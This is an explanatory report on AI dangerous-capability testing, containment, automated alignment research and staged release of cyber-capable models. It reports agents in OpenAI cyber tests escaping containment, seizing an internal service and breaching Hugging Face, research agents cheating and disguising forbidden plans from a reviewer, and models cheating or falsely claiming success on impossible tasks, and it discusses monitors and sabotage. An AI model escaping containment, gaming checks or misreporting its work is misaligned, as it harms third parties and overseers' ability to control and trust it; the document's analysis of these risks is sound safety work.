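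Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to take part.

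OpenAI's technical report shows that there had been earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another notes on the internal service, and some use a flaw in it to reach the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; the staff on call advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the service and takes it offline |
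| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents begin using another flaw to get out |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and links it to Hugging Face |

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier.

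### What changed after the attack?

OpenAI has restricted network access from its research systems and now requires high-risk model code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation. If its expanded monitoring raises a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

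Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that these measures would have worked. The METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover safeguards or planned fixes, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether developers' fixes address those causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

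On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. Christiano had expected an event of that kind to influence policy more than test results would. Two members of the US Congress cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that their draft was dated 13 July, before the public knew of the attack. The bill would require companies to report incidents only if they happen outside structured testing, so it might not have required OpenAI to report this one.

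### Was the testing at fault, or the containment?

The case against testing is stronger than it first appears. To get an accurate measurement, testers turn off safeguards, give agents plenty of time and set them very hard tasks. OpenAI did all three, which made an escape more likely. OpenAI can't simply delete the tasks that no model has solved, because some may be possible and would show when a model reaches a new level. Someone would have to check by hand whether each one is possible.

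Still, poor containment was the bigger cause. OpenAI had weeks of warning, and it resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the service. Agents had begun misusing that service in May, during ordinary training, when one of them couldn't open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. A company that ran no dangerous-capability tests could have had the same problem, and might have known less about what its models could do once they got out.

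The attack is a reason not to test a model in an environment that is secure only if the model is weak. Testers don't know how capable a model is until they have tested it, so they should build containment that would hold a model above the threshold they are testing for. This makes tests slower and more expensive, and some small organisations may be unable to run the riskiest ones safely.

### Which models are most worth testing?

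Testing is most valuable when the result could change a decision that would be hard to reverse. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back and anyone can then remove the safeguards or train the model further. Before publishing, the developer should give the model the kind of further training that CTF-Dojo used, then test it and compare it with models that people can already download. If it is no more capable than those, releasing it adds little risk.

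There is also a strong case for measuring any model near a threshold, where a small error could lead a developer to leave out safeguards the model needs. This includes models that customers will never use. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was such a model, so a developer that tests only before a public release could miss its most dangerous model.

Testing is least valuable for a model that scores well below an older one that the public has used without trouble. A quick comparison is enough unless the new model has had special training in a dangerous field. Another hacking test is also of little use for a model that OpenAI already treats as Critical, since the result wouldn't change how the company handles it. Testing whether the model's safeguards work would be more useful.

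## Can moderately capable models do useful safety work?

A model that falls short of a dangerous threshold may still be able to write tests, check other models or find better ways to train them. In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that there might be a range of capability in which such work is especially worthwhile. He called it a "sweet spot" and gave it two conditions:

- The models are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to use that ability.
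- The models have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people take.

This range ends where a developer's safeguards would no longer stop a model from taking control, whereas many of the thresholds in developers' policies concern how much a model could help people cause harm. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber, for example, but it could still be in the range if OpenAI's safeguards would stop it from taking control. Better containment widens the range, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a developer can badly overestimate its containment.

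Carlsmith thinks a good time to slow AI development could be when models can help substantially with safety work but aren't yet capable of taking over. He doesn't consider this a decisive reason to wait, because restraint may get easier with practice, and people have good reason to distrust a company that promises to slow down at the last moment.

### Why the range might be too short to use

Carlsmith isn't sure there is a range of capability in which models are very useful for safety but can't yet disempower humanity. If there is, models might pass through it quickly. Suppose a model at the top of the range can do tasks eight times as long as a model at the bottom. Time horizons would have to double three times to cross the range, which would take a year if they doubled every four months, or about nine months at the 89-day pace METR measured. Precautions that doubled the upper limit would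 add only three or four months.

He has three main objections to relying on AI for safety work:

- People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, so they can't get models to produce the good kind.
- A model that wants power may sabotage safety work while doing other work properly.
- A model capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, so people would have to align it before they could safely use it.

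Capability tests mostly help people judge whether a model is safe to use. If the tests show that it lacks the skills to take over, people can use it without first being sure of its motives. But a model that can't take over can still produce convincing work that is wrong.

A reader called John objected that Carlsmith's categories fit the debate about AI better than they fit AI itself, and that treating capability as a single quantity oversimplifies it. Carlsmith conceded that he might be relying too heavily on the existing debate but defended the simple picture. The objection has some force because real models have uneven abilities. A model can be excellent at running experiments and poor at deciding what they show, so a developer has to ask whether it is ready for a particular task.

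### Automating a process or automating research

A developer can automate a safety process without automating safety research. Suppose it wants a better monitor, a model that watches another model for misbehaviour. People could design a process in which one model invents tasks and another does them. The second model is sometimes told to misbehave in a way that software can check, such as writing a forbidden word to a file. The monitor tries to catch the misbehaviour, and the developer trains it on its mistakes. Models do the repetitive work, but people decide what counts as misbehaviour and how to measure success.

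To automate the research itself, a model would have to notice that monitors fail for some unexpected reason, think of a different kind of monitor, and choose experiments that would show whether it works.

Running a fixed process takes less judgement than running a whole research project, so weaker models can do it, and a developer can put each new model into the process as soon as the model is available. A developer that waits until models can run whole projects loses the safety improvements that earlier models could have made.

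### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most thorough measurement so far tested work that falls between these two kinds of automation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme. People chose ten common alignment failures and decided how to score them, and AI agents then had to find training methods to fix them.

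For each failure, the experiment went like this:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. They could see one another's code and scores.
3. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, so that it couldn't change the explanation to fit the result.
4. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data or had a stronger model supply the training answers.
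5. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
6. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which gives a lower score to a method that neglects one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%.

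The table shows the best method for each failure. Chen and colleagues later tried a leading method on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the one the agents had worked on.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
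| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that is in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
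| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

### Did the improvements carry over?

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks were harder tests than others. The one for prompt injection changed the setting by having the model act as an agent with tools, while the one for power seeking used new games from a collection the agents were already optimising for.

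The methods also worked on the larger models, the biggest of which had 14 billion parameters. That is still small, but in a separate experiment agents spent a week on each of two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

The researchers also checked the models with Petri, an automated auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the trained model for up to five turns and graded its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Petri is also an example of a fixed process that a model can run. But Anthropic's models did the research, the auditing and the grading, so they could share blind spots.

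The methods reduced performance on some other tasks, which the headline results don't show. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed general knowledge, maths or instruction-following, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten runs probably isn't. The method for reward hacking, which had the best safety score, also lowered the maths score by 10 points.

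The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" fits the evidence better than "reliably", because all ten failures already had benchmarks and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. If a new failure appeared only in more capable models, the agents would have no benchmark score to improve.

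### Were the agents better than human researchers?

The human baseline came from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

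Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of about 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it really was.

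The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the GPUs. Eight hours of a human researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. For a problem with a good automatic score, it makes sense for people to choose the problem and refine the results while agents do the searching, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

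Thirty runs started from the human ideas, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This may reflect the problems more than the agents' creativity, since the agents relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known approach. In a single test, also on sycophancy, removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap closed from about 29% to 21%.

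### Cheating, and help with a stronger model

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used a monitor to review the agents' work and reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it made training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt, and only one such attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard.

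The attempts were fairly clumsy, and the agents often wrote down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A model that tried harder could make the rate look lower while doing more damage.

For most of the study, a strong model trained much weaker ones. In future, developers will want weaker models to train stronger ones, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version.

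This is promising because the weaker of the two models did the work. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit, so the 65% partly measures how well it learned to satisfy that audit. Anthropic's full training also had to deal with problems outside the ten failures.

### Why scored work comes first

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research projects, and reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Those agents mostly ran on Claude Opus 4.8 too, so the same model did well at one kind of AI research and badly at another within a few months. Much of the difference is probably that the first kind had a clear score. An agent with a clear score can try 150 methods and keep the winner without knowing why it works. On an open-ended project, it has to judge whether a weak early result means that the idea is bad, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up on ideas too soon.

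A score helps in two ways. Developers can train models directly on it, and they can use it to see whether a new prompt or tool has helped. In his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, there is a clear measure to improve, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.
- In normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. Much of the research on what happens inside models is like this.
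- In conceptual research, people mostly have to think and argue. Examples include working out how a future model might cause harm, or whether a whole safety strategy makes sense.

He worries most about evaluating conceptual research, because people have a good record of judging science but a poor record of settling philosophical disputes. But he thinks it isn't yet clear that conceptual research will be much harder to automate in practice. It might even be easier in one respect, since feedback on it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

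A good score can still mislead if it comes from an unrealistic setting. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Success meant closing the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days by improving existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

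But both models in that experiment were tiny, and the results "vanished in production", according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A developer should treat a success on a small model as a promising idea until it has worked on a model the company uses. The code for both of Anthropic's experiments is public, so outsiders can at least check the small-scale results.

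### Work that nobody can easily grade

One approach to conceptual work is to have a model grade it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. Training on scores from an "expert" grader gave the largest improvement, and training on a weaker grader's scores gave 39% of that improvement. In another setting, with Qwen3-8B, the weaker grader's scores gave only 8%. The expert was also a model, so even the full improvement shows only that a better AI grader scored the plans higher, which doesn't necessarily mean they were good.

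Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that safety work done by models could go badly wrong even if no model is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement tends to err in the same direction. Models trained on these flawed judgements learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

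One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a future model, since nobody can safely release that model to see what it does. Another is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies suggest a model is safe, but all of them assume that it can't recognise a test. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, which would make the studies worthless, ten more of the same kind wouldn't reduce that chance. Each study could be sound given its assumption, and the overall conclusion could still be stated with far too much confidence.

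Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Some will be mistakes that no person would make. They give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same errors, and they can produce more research than people can read.

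There is some evidence that models behave worse when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. This behavior is easy to detect when the testers know the tasks are impossible. It would be harder to detect in conceptual research, where nobody knows in advance which questions have no good answer.

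Carlsmith is more hopeful. He wants to automate experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For instance, agents could run thousands of experiments on whether people reach better conclusions after hearing two models debate. Agents could also study when models that are honest on checkable tasks stay honest on uncheckable ones. He thinks people may need few untestable ideas to reach the point where AI can do alignment research as well as top experts.

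Bowkis and colleagues agree that these are the leading approaches but doubt that debate and similar methods can handle pieces of evidence that share the same flaws. The disagreement is partly about how much conceptual work people can postpone. If someone has to judge the overall safety of each new model before using it to study the next, conceptual work is needed from the start. People can make these judgments themselves for now, and Carlsmith's plan depends on them judging well until the methods improve.

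### Will capabilities research speed up first?

Even if models are useful for safety, they might be more useful for making AI more capable. One forecaster tried to predict which areas of AI research would first become ten times as fast. The forecaster and three chatbots rated ten areas on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on new insights. Their ratings were combined into a score for each area, and a higher score means that AI should speed up the area sooner.

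| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 5.93 | Agent scaffolds | 7.35 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 5.53 | Making and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Oversight of work that people can't check alone | 4.76 | Training after the main run | 6.21 |
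| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for the main training run | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The forecaster concluded that most capabilities research would speed up before safety research. Capabilities research has clearer feedback, relies more on engineering, and offers companies more profit. A misaligned model would also have a reason to sabotage safety research. The main factor in safety research's favour is that capabilities experiments often need a lot of computing power, which extra AI workers can't supply.

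The result depends almost entirely on feedback. Without that factor, the averages would have been 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. The conclusion would also reverse if computing power had a little more than twice its current weight. The forecaster chose the weights by judgement after about a week's work, so the table is more useful for explaining what might hold safety back than for making predictions.

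If safety research is likely to fall behind, that is a reason to start automating it now, as the forecaster also recommends. Researchers can also improve the feedback by making more safety problems measurable, as Chen and colleagues did. Carlsmith adds that poor feedback slows capabilities research too, since companies can't easily score a long-term research plan there either. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to find better ways to judge such work, and safety researchers could use those methods.

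These replies are good reasons to try, but they don't show that safety research will keep up with capabilities research. A company benefits from faster capabilities research even if it never solves the evaluation problems that matter most for safety, such as how to tell whether a model behaves well only when watched. Chan and colleagues want companies to keep several records, including one that compares the productivity of safety teams and other teams. That record would show whether the gap between them is growing.

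### How could a developer tell that a model is ready?

A high score on a dangerous-capability test may show that a model has the technical skill for some safety work, but not that people can use the work it produces. A good test of readiness would measure, at a minimum, how experts rate the work, how often it is wrong, how much effort it takes to check, and whether there are signs of sabotage.

A simple formula shows how the first three fit together. Let *q* be the share of a model's results that are correct, *V* the time each correct one saves, *s* the share of wrong results that reviewers catch, *H* the time lost when they miss one, and *c* the time it takes to check a result. If reviewers never reject correct work, the average time saved per result is

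*q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *s*) × *H* − *c*

Suppose a correct result saves 10 hours and an undetected mistake wastes 100. The table compares two kinds of work in which the model is right equally often.

| | Experiment with a clear score | Judgement about what the evidence implies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 90% | 90% |
| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Time to check | 2 hours | 4 hours |
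| Average time saved | 5 hours | −2 hours |

The model is useful for the experiment, but relying on it for the judgement would do more harm than good. If an undetected mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous model, the harm would be enormous, so the developer should use the model only to suggest ideas or objections for people to examine themselves.

To estimate *q*, a developer could have experts review a mixture of human and AI work without knowing which is which. Kirgis and colleagues came close to this, though their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Tasks with known answers would help measure how often the model makes a confident mistake. To estimate *c*, the developer should record how long the experts spend, including time spent on results that turn out to be wrong. The $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report doesn't include human checking.

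Sabotage needs a separate test, because a model sabotaging its work would put errors where reviewers were least likely to look. Reviewers who catch 80% of accidental mistakes might catch far fewer deliberate ones. A developer could have another team, or another model, hide errors in good work and then count how many the reviewers find. The developer could also give the model pairs of equally hard tasks, one of which would clearly help with safety, and check whether it does worse on the safety task.

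Passing such a test would be limited evidence. If reviewers found no sabotage in 300 results, the true rate could still be about 1%, even if they would have caught every case. At that rate, an automated research programme might produce about 100 sabotaged results out of 10,000. That may be acceptable if people can rerun the most important experiments, but not if a single false result could change whether they judge the next model safe to use.

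## How could test results decide what is deployed early, and to whom?

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. To decide who should get it, a developer needs to measure how much it helps with safety and defence as well as how much it helps cause harm, but company frameworks mainly cover harm.

Companies have good reason not to let benefits offset risks in their safety policies. A company already has a commercial incentive to notice the benefits of a release, and it could excuse a dangerous release by estimating them generously. But a developer that measures only harm can't tell when giving a model to defenders alone would be better than releasing it to everyone or withholding it. CSIS lists six things that dangerous-capability tests should measure, and the last is whether the same capability may also strengthen defence.

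### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a model that can find and exploit software flaws, but doesn't know whether it would help attackers a little or a lot. The developer can release the model to everyone or only to vetted users, whose identity and work it has checked. Each cell shows the benefit to defenders minus the harm from attackers.

| Release | Low uplift to attackers | High uplift to attackers |
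|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14 − 2 = 12 | 14 − 18 = −4 |
| Vetted users only | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Keeping the model back scores zero, so a vetted release is better than that in both cases. If there is a 30% chance that uplift is high, the expected results are:

- Everyone: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−4) = 7.2
- Vetted users only: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.4

The developer should therefore choose the vetted release. A perfect test would let it release the model to everyone if uplift is low and only to vetted users if uplift is high, for an expected result of 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 7 = 10.5. That is 2.1 units better than the vetted release without a test, so the developer should run the test if its expense, delay and risk of an accident together come to less than 2.1 units.

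The best choice changes when the two releases have the same expected result. If *p* is the chance of high uplift, this happens when

12 − 16*p* = 9 − 2*p*, or *p* = 3/14 ≈ 21%

Below 21%, the developer should release the model to everyone.

A test has no value for this decision if none of its results could move the developer across this line. Suppose a test flags 40% of high-uplift models and wrongly flags 20% of low-uplift ones. If the model passes, the chance of high uplift falls from 30% to about 24%, so the vetted release is still better, as it is if the model fails. The developer might run the test for another reason, such as tracking a trend, but it wouldn't change the release decision. A test that flags 80% of high-uplift models and wrongly flags 10% of the others would be worth about 1.2 units.

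Even an excellent test may add little when a model is clearly below a threshold. For example, if the chance of high uplift is 2%, a perfect test is worth about 0.2 units.

The benefit to defenders matters just as much. Suppose the model is half as useful to them, so that the benefits are 7 and 5 instead of 14 and 10. The choice now changes when the chance of high uplift is about 7%, instead of 21%. If that chance were 15%, the developer should release the more useful model to everyone and the less useful one only to vetted users. The risk from attackers is the same in both cases, so a developer that measured only that risk would miss the difference.

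### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Early access for selected defenders has gone furthest in cyber defence. In the weeks before April 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote many working exploits. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

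The same findings showed that the model could greatly help defenders and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. When Anthropic announced the project, it cited these findings and benchmark scores rather than a capability threshold. It didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

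By June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic introduced three access tiers for security professionals, who can apply for the tier that suits their work.

Within weeks of the restricted release, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained access to Mythos. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was looking into unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it had found no sign of a breach beyond the contractor's environment.

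A leak makes vetted access less attractive, but it doesn't necessarily make broad release better. In the worked example, suppose a leak raises the harm of a vetted release of a high-uplift model from 3 to 18, the same harm as releasing it to everyone. The result falls from 7 to −8. If the chance of high uplift is 30%, vetted release is still the better choice unless the chance of a leak is above about 27%.

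### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes them:

- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that block some security work. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders.
- Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

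OpenAI judged GPT-5.6-Cyber's cyber capability to be High but below Critical. It still restricted the model, largely because of the kinds of requests the model will carry out. The table shows how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
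| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The gap in skill is much smaller. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but worse on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well. A developer that looked only at capability scores might not see why one model needs much tighter control than the other.

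To get access, users have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work. By June, OpenAI had also arranged access for several governments and EU institutions, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Security companies can use its models in their own products, which lets their customers benefit without using the models directly.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Attackers could combine the two flaws, and Google has fixed one of them, which was high-severity. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel, and in August it was still working with others to get them fixed.

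Some of the clearest evidence of protection comes from Poland. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a cybersecurity team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes are available for all four.

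### Many flaws found, far fewer fixed

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. The table compares Anthropic's work on open-source software with Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak in which the security firm Trail of Bits helps open-source projects. The first column combines figures from Anthropic (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The second column's figures come from Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), a Brazilian news report.

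| | Anthropic, 2 November | Patch the Planet, 25 October |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 | 1,995 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 | Not given |
| Patches written | Not given | 679 |
| Flaws patched, or patches accepted | 629 | 466 |

Anthropic had about 19 times as many findings but only about 1.35 times as many fixes. These ratios are rough because the two programmes count findings differently, but people's capacity to check and fix flaws now seems to limit progress more than the models' ability to find them. In Patch the Planet, experts remove duplicates and test patches before sending them to the maintainers, who are often a handful of people with little time.

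VulnCheck, a security company, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, taken from Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says a flaw counts as patched once a patch has landed after the report. But the ledger probably leaves out many recent fixes, because Anthropic publishes the details only after the disclosure period ends. Both figures probably also leave out flaws that partners fixed in their own software. For instance, Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch over 270 flaws in Firefox, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

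VulnCheck's criticism of the burden on maintainers is more convincing. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can opt into, and VulnCheck says it leaves maintainers to check the results. One such project, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. One project isn't a fair sample, but a developer shouldn't assume that a high rate of genuine findings under expert review will hold without that review.

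VulnCheck also argues that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. But a successful programme would also produce a low figure, because flaws that defenders fix before attackers find them count as unexploited. Such low rates are also fairly normal. Microsoft has published more than 4,000 flaws this year, but only 26 Microsoft flaws have entered the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws in that time, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

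A useful measure of how much a model helps defenders would count the fixes that users have installed, and give most weight to the flaws that attackers would probably have used. If a new model doubles the number of flaws reported but the extra work halves the share that maintainers fix, defenders are no better off. A developer could compare security teams with and without the model, as Hong and colleagues did with novices in a laboratory.

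### How long does the head start last?

Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months overall in recent estimates. On cyber tasks, two leading Chinese models trailed by four to seven months. Once attackers can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, restricting the closed model no longer protects much.

If the lag on cyber tasks applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, open-weight models would catch up with it between early August and early November. They may take longer, because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend in AISI's tests.

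Normal security practice can use up much of that time. Anthropic describes the convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes first. If a flaw takes the full 90 days, a four-month lead leaves about one month for everyone to install the fix, and a seven-month lead leaves about four.

Installing fixes is becoming a bottleneck too. In October, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws at once, about 14 times its usual monthly number, and credited AI for the increase. Administrators have to test and install them all. Publishing a fix also puts anyone who is slow to install it at greater risk, because attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong with the old version. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a Google finding that at least one group no longer needs a human to turn a newly released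 patch into a working attack.

Details of a flaw can also leak before a fix is ready. Hackaday reports that this happened to the research firm Calif, which works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, with a PHP flaw in October and a Java flaw in November. It isn't clear whether either discovery was connected to Daybreak. The Java flaw became public on 17 November, and fixes came out that afternoon.

Delays will probably also reduce the benefit of using AI for other safety work. In a scenario that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls quite optimistic, AI makes this work three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another, which adds 11 years' worth of work (2 + 9). His rough estimate is that integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might take away half of that, leaving about six. The estimate isn't based on an experiment, but the slow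 progress from findings to fixes in cyber defence makes a loss of that size plausible.

### When should access widen?

A developer can use staged access, which means starting with a small group and widening it as evidence comes in. The results needed at each stage could look something like this:

1. The developer and outside testers find that the model helps defenders, and that containment is good enough for vetted users to run it.
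2. Organisations that maintain critical software get access. They fix the most serious flaws, and enough users install the fixes.
3. Security companies and smaller organisations get access if monitoring in the first group found little misuse and few leaks.
4. The public gets access if the safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them, or if attackers would gain little because equally good models are already available.

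The last condition means that a model's uplift can fall from high to low even if the model doesn't change. In the worked example, if an equally good open-weight model were released, the chance of high uplift might fall from 30% to 10%, which would make broad release the better choice. Developers should therefore decide in advance when to review a restriction, or they might keep a useful model from most defenders long after attackers have an equivalent.

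The developer may also need to narrow access again if it finds misuse. It can't do that after publishing the weights, so publishing them should be the last step.

### Building protective tools before they are needed

A proposal for "AI tools for existential security" would go beyond early access. It calls on people to build protective applications of AI as soon as models are capable enough, instead of waiting for the market to supply them. The tools fall into three groups:

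- Tools for understanding, such as forecasting systems and reliable fact-checkers.
- Tools for coordination, such as AI negotiators, or systems that check whether each side is keeping an agreement.
- Tools for particular risks, such as automated alignment research, better information security, and systems that detect a new virus early or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

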